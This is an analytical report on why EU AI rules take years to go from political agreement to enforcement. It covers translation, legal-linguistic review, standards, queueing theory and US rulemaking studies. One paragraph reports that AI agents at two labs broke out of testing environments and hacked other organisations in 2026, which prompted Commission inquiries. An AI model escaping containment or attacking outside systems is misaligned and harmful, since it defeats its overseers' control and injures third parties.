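# Administrative Throughput and the Pace of AI Regulation

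## How an AI rule gets from political agreement to enforcement

Administrative throughput is the amount of work that public bodies complete in a given time, such as translating texts, finishing technical standards, hiring staff and closing cases. An AI law changes little on the day politicians agree on it, because officials still have to settle the final wording, translate and publish it, explain to companies how to comply, and find people to enforce it. In the European Union, where most of the evidence comes from, this has taken years. Slow administration may account for much of that time, or politicians may have wanted the rules to arrive later. It is hard to tell which from the dates alone.

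The EU's general law on AI is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents member state governments, amended and passed it, and it took effect as law on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The next level down is high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council amended the Act through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk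 rules.

A rule in the Act passes through twelve stages: political agreement, drafting of the final text, legal-linguistic review and translation, formal votes, signature, publication, entry into force, phased application, standards and guidelines, designation of authorities, hiring, and the first cases. The stages up to entry into force mostly happen in sequence. The later ones overlap, and work on standards began before the law existed.

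### From political deal to published law

The Parliament and the Council have to agree on an identical text, as Del Monte explains in *Understanding trilogue* (2021). They usually do so in trilogues, meetings of a few negotiators from each institution with the Commission present. The last trilogue produces a set of agreed changes to the Commission's proposal, which are in one language and not yet ready to publish.

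The European Parliament's procedure handbook (2020) describes the steps that follow a political agreement. Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, confirms the deal in a letter to the chair of the responsible parliamentary committee. Lawyer-linguists, officials who check that a legal text is sound and means the same in every official language, then merge the agreed changes into the proposal. They send the result to the translators and revise the original-language version. If their changes require it, they consult the Parliament's negotiators, and the Council holds a meeting of national experts. Finally, they bring all the other versions into line with the original. The process usually takes eight weeks from the Coreper letter.

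Delegates settle only the base language version in person, and the other versions follow from it. In its notice for one such meeting, the Council of the EU told delegates that they would receive the other versions on 12 September and have until 22 September to comment. This review happens before the vote because, in principle, nobody changes the text afterwards. Correcting an error after the vote requires a corrigendum (a formal correction), and finishing the review that way normally takes significantly longer.

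After the Parliament votes in plenary and the Council adopts the same text, the President of the Parliament and a representative of the Council presidency sign it together. By custom they sign around a plenary session, so a finished law can wait some days for the next one. The law is then published in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, and enters into force on the twentieth day after publication unless the legislators decide otherwise. The AI Act followed this default, with publication on 12 July 2024 and entry into force on 1 August.

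The amendment moved faster. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a client note from the law firm White & Case. The Official Journal of the European Union published it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July because legislators had cut the usual twenty-day wait to three days as a matter of urgency. The old high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August.

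### When the rules apply

Companies have few duties when the law first enters into force. Their duties start in stages, and the amendment changed the dates of some stages. The dates below come from the amended law and from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rule | Applies from | Date before the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Same |
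| Duties of GPAI model providers | 2 August 2025 | Same |
| Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI models | 2 August 2026 | Same |
| Ninth prohibition (non-consensual sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material) | 2 December 2026 | No such rule |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

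Many high-risk systems will not have to comply on the date in the table. If a system is already on the market by then, the rules apply to it only once its provider significantly changes the design. This exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, provided that at least one unit was lawfully sold before the date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Postponing the date therefore has a lasting effect, because companies get longer to bring systems to market under the old conditions and can keep selling those systems unchanged.

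### Standards, authorities and first cases

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack, but it states these requirements in general terms. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that spells out how to meet them. Standards bodies write it at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cites it in the Official Journal. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the AI Act. A company that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume its product meets the requirements the standard covers. Without a cited standard to follow, a company has to decide for itself what counts as accurate enough and then defend that decision. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission can adopt its own technical requirements, called common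 specifications.

The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, fourteen months before the Act was published, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies missed two deadlines, and the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models. It points companies to a voluntary Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

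The Commission writes the guidelines itself. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists several that it has yet to publish. One set, on how the high-risk duties fit with existing product-safety law, is due by 1 August 2027. Guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027. If the Commission publishes that guidance on the deadline, companies will have three months to act on it before the stand-alone high-risk rules apply.

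Each member state also had until 2 August 2025 to designate the national competent authorities that supervise the Act on its territory. These include market surveillance authorities, which check systems in use and investigate suspected breaches, and notifying authorities, which vet the organisations ("notified bodies") that assess certain products before sale. Until a government names a notifying authority, nobody can approve a notified body under the Act, and without an approved body, a product that needs outside assessment cannot get it. As a temporary exception, the amendment lets notified bodies already approved under other product laws assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for product-embedded systems apply.

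At EU level the work falls to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, cites Article 3(47), which defines the Office as a function of the Commission. Because it is not a separate agency, its posts and money come out of the Commission's budget. The Office enforces the rules on GPAI models. The amendment also gave it sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms. In the same law, legislators wrote that the Commission should give the Office adequate resources, including "a sufficient number of permanent personnel". They did not specify a number, and they put the sentence in the recitals, the explanatory part of an EU law, which is not binding.

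The Office prefers to start by talking to companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues as the "first tool of choice". If those are not enough, the Office can demand information or access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn.

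The first test of the Act's enforcement came after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations in summer 2026. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that officials were still assessing the replies and that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. Four months after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission therefore had an inquiry under way but no formal case. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that time officials spent reading, waiting, or considering whether the Act covers models that escape from a test at all, a legal doubt that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October.

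### Four kinds of elapsed time

A stage's lead time is the time from its start to its completion, and it combines largely unrelated things.

Part of it is work. A translator is translating, a committee is drafting, an investigator is reading a company's replies.

Part of the delay is queueing, when a task is ready but nobody is free to do it. Before the European elections of 2024, the Parliament voted on a batch of laws that lawyer-linguists had not yet revised, and the Council of the EU (2024) noted that the incoming Parliament would have to approve the revised texts as corrigenda. The new Parliament approved twenty of them on 17 September 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament approves legislative proposals under corrigenda procedure* (2024). One was the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, which was published in the Official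 Journal on 20 November. The texts also had to wait for the new Parliament to vote, so a shortage of lawyer-linguists was not the only cause of the delay.

Legislators also write waiting periods into the law, mostly so that companies can prepare. Examples are the twenty days after publication and the four months, until 2 December 2026, that providers of existing generative AI systems received to start marking their output. Other periods give the legislators time to object. When the Commission fills in details of the AI Act through a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to do so and can add three more.

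Finally, politicians can change the date when rules start to apply. The amendment delayed the stand-alone high-risk rules by sixteen months and the product-embedded rules by twelve.

Time spent on work and in queues counts as administrative throughput because more staff, better tools or fewer tasks would shorten it. Waiting periods set by law do not count, because doubling the number of translators would not shorten them. Delay that politicians choose does not count either, at least not directly.

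Providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models had duties from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. That year was formally a waiting period for companies, but the AI Office also used it to set up the structures and hire the skilled staff it needed for enforcement. A preparation period can hide this kind of administrative work unless the work overruns.

The high-risk postponement is harder to classify as political or administrative. Politicians chose it, but the reasons they wrote into the law were that standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The Commission had first proposed tying the dates to whether the supporting material was ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's note, describes how the legislators replaced that with fixed dates. The Commission's version would have made the dates depend partly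 on the pace of administrative work. With fixed dates, that pace matters only through politicians' judgment of how late the work will be, which other motives can also influence.

### Why the later stages get less attention

Trilogues are easy to report on because they have opposing sides, a deadline and usually a late night. Legal-linguistic review has none of these, and its results are dull even to people with money at stake. A&O Shearman called the changes between the May 2026 deal on the amendment and its final text "mainly technical". After publication, there is no single event to report, as 27 governments designate authorities at different speeds, a standards committee works through drafts, and the AI Office's hiring depends on a budget line. Blame for the delay is also hard to assign. Companies know exactly how much time they gained, but the people who lose by the delay, such as a job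 applicant whose CV goes through an unchecked system, will mostly never know it.

Even specialists sometimes misreport when an EU law has been adopted. In March 2026 Agence Europe, a news agency that covers little except the EU, had to correct its report that the Parliament's adoption of an anti-corruption directive was "final". Agence Europe's *Details of European Parliament’s adoption of EU anti-corruption directive* (2026) made clear that the Council still had to adopt it. The European Parliamentary Research Service dates the adoption of the Digital Omnibus on AI to 29 May 2026, but the Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. These two small errors prove little about the press in general. The delay to the high-risk standards did eventually reach the floor of the Parliament, because changing the dates required a new law.

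## Theory: when administrative work sets the pace of regulation

Legal scholars worried about slow regulation long before the AI Act. They disagree about what causes the delay, and some doubt that procedure causes much of it. Project planners and mathematicians have separately worked out how delays combine and how queues form, and their results also apply to public offices.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

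Scholars of law and technology use the term "pacing problem" for the growing gap between new technology and the rules that govern it. Technology speeds up while legislatures, agencies and courts stay slow or get slower, so some products fall under rules written for older ones and others under no rules at all. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University and one of the main writers on the subject, favours soft law, meaning codes, guidelines and other commitments that no authority can directly enforce. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he admits that soft law is a poor tool for governing AI but argues that the alternatives are worse.

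The pacing problem concerns the speed of regulation relative to technology, so it implies little about administration in particular. A gap can open because regulators slow down, or because technology accelerates while they work as fast as they did in 1980. A deadlocked parliament can cause it as easily as an understaffed agency. Someone could accept Marchant's account of the gap and still think that hiring more standards writers would do nothing to close it.

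David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a problem that would remain even if regulators were quick. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and users depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out badly.

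Delay does the most damage in the later phase of this dilemma, when people know about the harm and the technology is still becoming entrenched. The AI Act makes some of that entrenchment permanent by exempting high-risk systems already on the market.

### Ossified rulemaking

American administrative lawyers have a more specific theory. US federal agencies write most of their rules through "notice and comment", in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites public comments, and then publishes the final rule with an explanation. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires little more than that. Presidents later added economic analyses and a review by the White House budget office, Congress added other analyses, and courts began to take a "hard look" at agencies' reasoning. *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity, 1992) argued that the process had become so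 burdensome that agencies were looking for ways around it, a condition that another lawyer, Donald Elliott, had named "ossification".

*Justice Denied* (McGarity, 2013), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes how the burden builds up. Because a court can send a whole rule back if the agency failed to answer one significant comment, companies that oppose the rule hire lawyers and consultants to attack every detail, and the agency has to answer each attack. Some agencies largely give up on writing rules. By McGarity's account, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers, stopped setting standards for hazardous chemicals in 2001 and did not propose another until 2013. The car safety regulator came to rely on recalling defective vehicles instead of writing rules.

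For years the evidence for ossification consisted mostly of case studies like these. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested it statistically in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), using data on all active rule-writing federal agencies from 1983 to 2006. The data covered 14,495 rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). They compared the time from proposal to final rule for rules that had to pass extra procedures, such as White House review, and rules that did not, controlling for budgets and deadlines. The extra procedures were associated with faster completion. White House review was associated with added delay only among the minority of rules that were already taking well over 21 months.

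Yackee and Yackee suspected that agencies pay more attention to rules the White House is watching. That is plausible, but the result calls for caution because the White House tends to review important rules, which agencies might have pushed through quickly anyway. The data also start in 1983, after most of the extra procedures had been introduced, so they don't cover the period before those procedures.

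A second study, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012), supplied one. It covered every notice-and-comment rule that the US Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990. The department manages federal land, national parks and wildlife, and its main agencies existed throughout the period. Yackee and Yackee matched 2,718 final rules to their proposals and divided them at the mid-1970s, when ossification had supposedly set in.

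| Interior Department rules | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Final within 200 days of proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final within one year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |

The department also produced over 50% more rules a year in the later period, and the authors found no sign that it was replacing rules with press releases or internal orders.

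Rules did get slower, and much slower on the 200-day measure, but Yackee and Yackee argue that they did not become *too* slow. McGarity had claimed that rules once took one or two years and later took five, but only seventeen rules in the Interior data took five years or more. Agencies also used some of the added time to respond to comments more fully. A typical final rule from 1959 included a one-sentence statement that officials had considered "all relevant matters presented", while a 1986 rule on signs and structures in a Washington park included nearly 6,000 words of replies to comments.

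The comparison cannot show that procedure caused the slowdown. The Endangered Species Act of 1973, for example, gave the Fish and Wildlife Service a stream of contested scientific decisions. From 1974 on, the Service finished nearly all its other rules within a year, but slightly under 60% of its endangered-species rules.

*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce 2012) made two objections that also matter outside the United States. One is that measuring from the published proposal starts too late, because an agency that expects a lawsuit does most of its work before then. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters had studied ninety rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency and found an average of about four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. Pierce applied that ratio to the Interior rules and raised their estimated duration from two years to between six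 and eight. This extrapolation is weak, because the ninety rules were emission standards for toxic air pollutants, and rules on hunting or grazing probably do not need four years of preparation. But the objection about when to start measuring holds, and it applies to the AI Act's high-risk standards too, since the Commission requested them well before the Act was published.

Pierce also objects that ossification affects only the hundred or so rules a year with large economic stakes, and that averaging over thousands of minor rules hides the effect. McGarity conceded in 2013 that notice and comment works reasonably well for routine rules, and even for many major ones, and limited the ossification claim to "high stakes" rules. The narrower claim is more believable but harder to test, because if the rules that count are the ones that companies fight hardest, they will be slow under almost any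 procedure. Pierce acknowledged that nobody had yet measured a large sample of such rules.

The AI Act is a high-stakes rule by any definition, so we can infer little about it from the reassuring averages from the Interior Department. The American mechanism also applies only imperfectly, because neither the legislators who wrote the Act nor the standards committee writing much of its technical detail works under notice and comment.

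### The critical path

Most of the work on an AI rule after publication happens in parallel, so the earliest possible finishing date is set by the longest chain of dependent stages, which project planners call the critical path. Suppose a rule needs technical standards, official guidelines and designated national authorities, that all three start on the same day, and that the rule is ready when the last is done. The numbers in this table are invented.

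| Invented example | Standards | Guidelines | Designation | Rule ready after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 36 months | 18 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| Designation takes half as long | 36 months | 18 months | 6 months | 36 months |
| Standards take 15 months | 15 months | 18 months | 12 months | 18 months |

Halving the designation time does not bring the rule forward, because designation already had 24 months to spare. Cutting the standards work from 36 months to 15 saves 21 months but brings the rule forward by only 18, because the guidelines then take the longest. Designation could also become critical if another step had to wait for it. If an authority needed another 24 months after designation to approve the bodies that inspect products, the two steps together would take 36 months, the same as the standards.

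Parallel stages also finish later than their averages suggest. Suppose a rule needs two stages that run at the same time, each equally likely to take 12 or 24 months, independently of the other. Each stage takes 18 months on average, but both finish in 12 months only a quarter of the time. Otherwise the pair takes 24 months, so the average wait is 21 months. Planners who allow a realistic average for every stage will therefore tend to miss the overall date, even if no one works slowly.

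The law can add another path by fixing the date on which a rule applies. Suppose the legislators in the example had set that date at 24 months, but the standards are not ready until 36 months. If they wait for the standards, the rule slips by a year, and faster standards could recover at most that year. If they apply the rule without standards, it takes effect at 24 months in every row of the table, and no administrative stage delays it.

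Companies can comply with the AI Act without a harmonised standard, so the high-risk rules could be enforced before the standards are ready. Calling late standards a bottleneck therefore assumes a political judgment that enforcing the rules without them would be wrong or unworkable.

### Queues

Critical path analysis takes the length of each stage as given. But when a stage handles many similar items, such as complaints or translations, its length depends on how many other items are waiting.

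John Little, an operations researcher, proved in 1961 that in a stable system the average number of open items equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time an item spends in the system. If a regulator has 900 open cases and receives and closes about 300 a year, the average case takes about three years. Outsiders can use this relationship to estimate how long cases take from a regulator's yearly totals alone, such as those for GDPR complaints.

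The estimate assumes that arrivals and closures roughly balance. If 400 cases arrive each year and the regulator still closes 300, the backlog grows by 100 a year and later complainants wait longer than earlier ones. The average can also combine simple cases closed in weeks with difficult ones that stay open for a decade. It includes all elapsed time, even the months when the regulator was waiting for a company's lawyers or a court.

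Little's law does not explain why there are 900 open cases in the first place. One reason is that queues grow sharply as an office approaches full capacity. In the simplest model, cases arrive at random, one official handles them one at a time, and handling times vary at random around a fixed average. The average time in the system, including the handling itself, is then

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

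If an official can handle 10 cases a month and receives 8, the average case takes half a month to complete. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two months. A 19% increase in workload quadruples the completion time, although the official still needs only a tenth of a month to work on each case, which spends the rest of the time waiting. By Little's law, the number of open cases rises from 4 to 19.

This happens because an official cannot save idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one, while unfinished cases from a busy week do carry over. With little spare capacity, there are few quiet weeks in which to catch up. The same arithmetic means that adding staff can shorten delays considerably. If arrivals stay at 9.5 cases a month and capacity rises from 10 to 11, the average falls from two months to two-thirds of a month.

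Real regulators have several officials, sort their cases, and drop some of them, so the formula is a rough guide. It still shows that, contrary to a common inference, an office with a long backlog may be only slightly short of staff, and a budget that looks nearly adequate on paper can produce very long waits. Once cases arrive faster than the office can handle them, the formula no longer applies and the backlog grows for as long as the imbalance lasts. Managers then usually start to ration, by opening fewer investigations or settling early. Measures of duration will not capture the cases that are never opened as a result.

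Deadlines can move one item up a queue without shortening the queue. An official at the Fish and Wildlife Service told Yackee and Yackee that rules with a court deadline got absolute priority, while the Service had some latitude to miss deadlines set by Congress. Elliott worried that rules without any deadline would slip as a result. *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, an empirical study of US agencies, reports that deadlines speed up agency action only modestly.

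### The test for a bottleneck

This evidence can show that a stage was slow, that it lay on the critical path, and that the slowness came from a queue. To call the stage a bottleneck, one also has to know whether faster administration would have brought the rule into effect sooner, or whether politics would have delayed it anyway.

There is good evidence that politics sometimes sets the pace of regulation. In *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), Rachel Augustine Potter studied more than 11,000 rules from 150 US federal bureaus. Rules moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more likely to oppose the agency, and the complexity of the rule did not explain the difference. Potter concludes that officials speed rules up when the political climate is favorable and stall when it is hostile, hoping it will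 improve. From outside, this stalling looks like slow progress on a difficult rule, but extra staff would not shorten it.

Most delays probably have both political and administrative causes. Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, treats a missed statutory deadline as the result of limits on both what is politically feasible and what an agency's managers have the capacity to do. These constraints affect each other. Politicians set regulators' budgets, so a government that dislikes a rule can underfund the office that enforces it, creating a real backlog with a political cause. Administrative delays can also affect politics, since a standard that arrives two years late gives companies two more years to argue that the rule itself should be postponed.

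A single case is rarely enough to tell whether administrative capacity or politics set the pace of regulation. The Regulatory Review points out that one slow rule under White House review is not enough to tell whether the review, uncertainty about the policy or a dispute inside the agency caused the delay. Stronger evidence would come from cases where capacity changed and the politics did not, such as a translation service that got faster tools. If translation then took less time but the date of the law did not move, translation was not a bottleneck. Comparing governments also helps, because all 27 EU members have to designate authorities under the same AI Act, but their budgets and enthusiasm differ widely. It also helps to know who had the power to change the date, and whether they acted before or after the administrative work fell behind.

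### When slowness is useful

Even a true bottleneck may be worth keeping. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes in *Agency Delay* that reasoned decisions take some time and that unjustified delay has significant costs.

*Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (Carrigan and Mills, 2019) offers evidence that speed causes errors. It examines who worked closely on economically significant US rules proposed from 2007 to 2010. Adding one more type of specialist to the core group, such as an economist or a lawyer, was associated with a reduction of more than 30% in the time to finish the rule. But a rule finished one standard deviation faster (a typical amount of variation between rules) was over 7 percentage points more likely to have some part struck down in court. This is a correlation, and it does not show whether the faster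 rules were rushed or just spent less time in a queue. Still, these are the high-stakes rules that Pierce wanted someone to study, and the finding is a reason not to treat every month saved as a gain.

A slow legislative process can also give lawmakers time to learn. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, so they were able to add one.

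The reply is that people learn during a delay only if someone is studying the problem, and nobody learns anything from a file waiting in a queue. A quick legislature could also have passed the Act in 2022 and amended it in 2023, provided that amending was easy. McGarity objects to American procedure partly because it makes revision hard. Agencies that have struggled through one rulemaking have good reason to leave the result alone, and the Environmental Protection Agency, which must review its air quality standards every five years, has rarely done so without a lawsuit. Slow procedure of this kind delays the first rule and then makes its mistakes hard to correct. Harm also continues during the delay; the workplace safety agency expected its 2013 proposal on silica dust to prevent nearly 700 deaths a year. On learning, I find the reply convincing, and Collingridge's preference for reversible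 decisions supports it.

Faster administrative work helps less with steps that require consent. People affected by a rule need time to read it and object, and governments need time to check that the text in their own language matches what they agreed to. Council delegates had ten days to comment on the other language versions. Cutting that period would save little time and leave more mistakes in the text until after the vote.

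## Legislative dates: translation and legal-linguistic review

Regulation No 1 obliges the EU institutions to draft regulations and publish the Official Journal in all the official languages. There were four when the Council adopted it in 1958, and there are now 24. In its 1982 CILFIT judgment, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that all the language versions are equally authentic. Negotiators agreed the AI Act in English, but the English text has no more legal force than the Maltese one. If two versions disagree, a judge has to compare them and consider the purpose of the rule.

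Authorities may also be unable to enforce an EU law that has not been published in the local language. Czech customs officials once fined a wine importer, Skoma-Lux, under EU customs rules that had not yet appeared in Czech in the Official Journal. The Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that a member state could not impose duties on individuals under such rules, even if they could have learned of the rules another way. On that reasoning, authorities in most of the EU could not have enforced an English-only AI Act.

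### One law in 24 versions

Lawyer-linguists from either the Parliament or the Council coordinate the review of each law, and their counterparts in the other institution check it. The European Parliament handbook puts translation before the revision of the original, so translators start on a text that is still changing. The lawyer-linguists later have to carry every change into 23 other language versions. Overlapping the two jobs saves time, but any late change could be missed in one of the languages.

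The amount of text probably does not explain why the process takes weeks. The Commission's translation department, with roughly two thousand staff, translated more than two million pages a year in the early 2020s. The AI Act fills about 140 pages of the Official Journal, so 23 translations make about 3,200 pages, or perhaps two or three times that in the shorter standard pages that translators count. That is about one working day's output for the department. The comparison is loose because the Parliament and the Council have their own, smaller translation services, but the gap between a day and two months is very large.

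A better explanation is that 24 checks run in parallel and the law can't proceed until the last one is finished. Few people are qualified to do the final legal check in any one language, and in a busy month they have other laws to check.

### Voting first and correcting later

In mid-January 2024 the Parliament and the Council still had 102 files open before the June elections, according to Table.Media's *Emergency procedure to ensure adoption until the election* (2024). Negotiators had until 9 February to finish, because translators and lawyer-linguists needed the roughly ten weeks before the last plenary session, on 22 to 25 April. The Parliament adopted 73 legislative acts in that session, according to the Council of the EU's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament at its plenary session* (2024).

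The AI Act's negotiators finished two months before the February cut-off, but the Parliament still voted before the legal-linguistic review was over. It approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote, noted that the text still needed a final lawyer-linguist check. According to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024), members had voted on a version that had not yet been translated or legally validated.

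The Parliament could do this because its rules let it correct a text after adopting it. Under Rule 241 of the rules of procedure published that November (European Parliament, 2023), the President first seeks the other institutions' agreement to the corrections. The responsible committee then examines the draft corrigendum and submits it to the full Parliament. The corrigendum counts as approved unless a political group or a minimum number of members asks for a vote within 24 hours of the announcement. The rule concerns errors in adopted texts, but before an election the institutions also use it to finish the legal-linguistic review.

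The AI Act's corrigendum came out on 16 April. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a short legal news item, describes its corrections to language, numbering and cross-references. Members had already voted on the uncorrected text. On 24 April no member objected to the corrected version, and it stood.

The early vote in March probably saved no time. The Council can adopt a law at this stage only in the wording of the Parliament's position, so it had to wait for the corrected text anyway, and the Parliament could have held its one vote in the April session. But the March vote guarded against delay, because if the review had slipped past April, the new Parliament would only have had to approve a corrigendum.

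Negotiators reached a deal on the Cyber Resilience Act on 30 November 2023, nine days before the AI Act deal. Its review ran past the elections, so its corrigendum had to wait for the new Parliament. The Act was published in the Official Journal almost a year after the deal and four months after the AI Act, although it is the shorter law. The same offices handled both texts in the same months. Managers may have put the AI Act first, or the Cyber Resilience Act may have had more problems; the dates are consistent with either explanation.

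### 216 days and 78 days

The table counts days from the political agreement on each law. The Council of the EU (2024) dates the AI Act deal to 8 December, which would add a day to its count. The AI Act's early dates come from a Future of Privacy Forum timeline, and its signature and publication dates come from the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*.

| Step | AI Act | Day | Digital Omnibus on AI | Day |
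|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 0 | 7 May 2026 | 0 |
| Coreper approves the deal | 2 February 2024 | 55 | 13 May 2026 | 6 |
| Parliament's committees vote | 13 February | 66 | 2 June | 26 |
| Parliament votes in plenary | 13 March | 95 | 16 June | 40 |
| Corrigendum published | 16 April | 129 | | |
| Parliament accepts corrigendum | 24 April | 137 | | |
| Council adopts | 21 May | 164 | 29 June | 53 |
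| Signature | 13 June | 187 | 8 July | 62 |
| Publication | 12 July | 216 | 24 July | 78 |
| Entry into force | 1 August | 236 | 27 July | 81 |

Coreper approved the AI Act 55 days after negotiators reached their deal, and the legal-linguistic review usually starts with Coreper's approval. During those 55 days, which included Christmas, negotiators had to turn the deal into a complete legal text, and governments had to decide whether they could accept it. Lawyer-linguists may have started on parts of the text before February, but no public record gives the date they received it.

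The next 74 days, from Coreper's approval to the corrigendum, are the best estimate of how long the review took. That is about two and a half weeks longer than the usual eight weeks, a small difference for a very long law in the busiest months of a five-year term. The committee and plenary votes during this period did not interrupt the review. Some of the time was certainly queueing, because the lawyer-linguists were also handling other laws, but nobody has published the hours they spent on each.

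The wording hardly changed after 16 April. The law firm Bird & Bird compared versions and reported in *The European Council adopts the EU AI Act* (2024) that the text the Council adopted on 21 May differed from the April one only in layout. Yet publication came 87 days after 16 April. The Parliament took eight days to accept the corrigendum, the Council took 27 to adopt the text, and the two institutions took 23 more to sign it. Publication took the remaining 29. These waits include some office work. The version prepared for the Council's vote, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), is dated 14 May, so it took almost three weeks to produce after the Parliament's acceptance.

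The wait for publication is the clearest example of a queue in this chronology, because no decisions remained. On 21 May the Council expected publication "in the coming days", but it took 52 days. An EU official told Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU's AI rulebook to be published in July*, that the wait was because the Act was too long and there were "a bunch of other acts" to publish. The official advised counting at least 20 working days from the signature, and publication took 21.

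The legal-linguistic review accounts for about a third of the 216 days, unless it began before February. The review and the wait for publication together account for nearly half. The rest of the time went to governments and members approving a text, or to the text waiting for a meeting.

The Omnibus went through the same steps in 78 days. Negotiators reached the deal early on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026), less than three months before the 2 August deadline. Coreper approved it six days later, as Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) reported. The usual eight weeks of review, counted from Coreper's approval, would have ended on 8 July, the day the two institutions signed the law. The Parliament had voted more than three weeks before the signing, by 423 to 57 with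 174 abstentions. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) is dated 29 June, thirteen days after the Parliament's vote, which left little time for a corrigendum in between. The lawyer-linguists had therefore presumably finished, or nearly finished, in about five weeks.

The Omnibus entered into force six days before the deadline because officials published it 16 days after signature and legislators had cut the standard twenty-day wait after publication to three days. If publication had taken 29 days, as it did for the AI Act, the Omnibus would have appeared on 6 August, four days too late. With the actual publication date but the standard wait, it would have entered into force on 13 August.

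The Omnibus took 138 fewer days than the AI Act. Of the days saved, 49 came before Coreper's approval, 48 between that approval and the Parliament's final acceptance of the text, and 41 in later steps, when little or nothing was left to review. Even if faster legal-linguistic work accounts for all 48 days saved in the middle period, it explains only about a third of the difference.

The Omnibus took longer per page than the AI Act, though short, urgent laws may still move quickly. The German text of the Omnibus runs to 41 pages in the Official Journal of the European Union, against about 140 for the AI Act. If time had risen in proportion to length, the Omnibus would have taken about nine weeks instead of eleven. Votes and signatures take about as long for a short text as for a long one.

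The AI Act also competed with more than a hundred other files before an election, which the Omnibus did not, and translators of the Omnibus could reuse vocabulary settled for the AI Act two years earlier. With only two laws and at least four differences between them, any one difference could explain most of the gap in speed. The Cyber Resilience Act was shorter than the AI Act but much slower, so length is not a reliable explanation. The Omnibus does show that the EU can take a modest AI law from deal to publication in eleven weeks when it wants to, though other files may have waited longer as a result.

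### How late publication moved the later dates

Legislators set most of the AI Act's original dates as intervals from its entry into force: six months for the prohibited practices, 12 for general-purpose models, 24 for most other rules and 36 for AI in regulated products. Each extra week before publication therefore delayed all these dates by a week.

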